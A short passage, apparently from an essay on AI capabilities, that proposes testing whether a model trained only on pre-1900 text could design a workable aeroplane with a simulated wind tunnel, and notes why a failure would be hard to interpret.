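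Somebody could turn their example into an experiment by training a model only on text printed before 1900, connecting it to a simulated wind tunnel, and seeing whether it designs a workable aeroplane. If it did, that would refute the claim that such systems cannot reason beyond the data they start with. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1900 than today's models train on, and the model might only have had too little training data.
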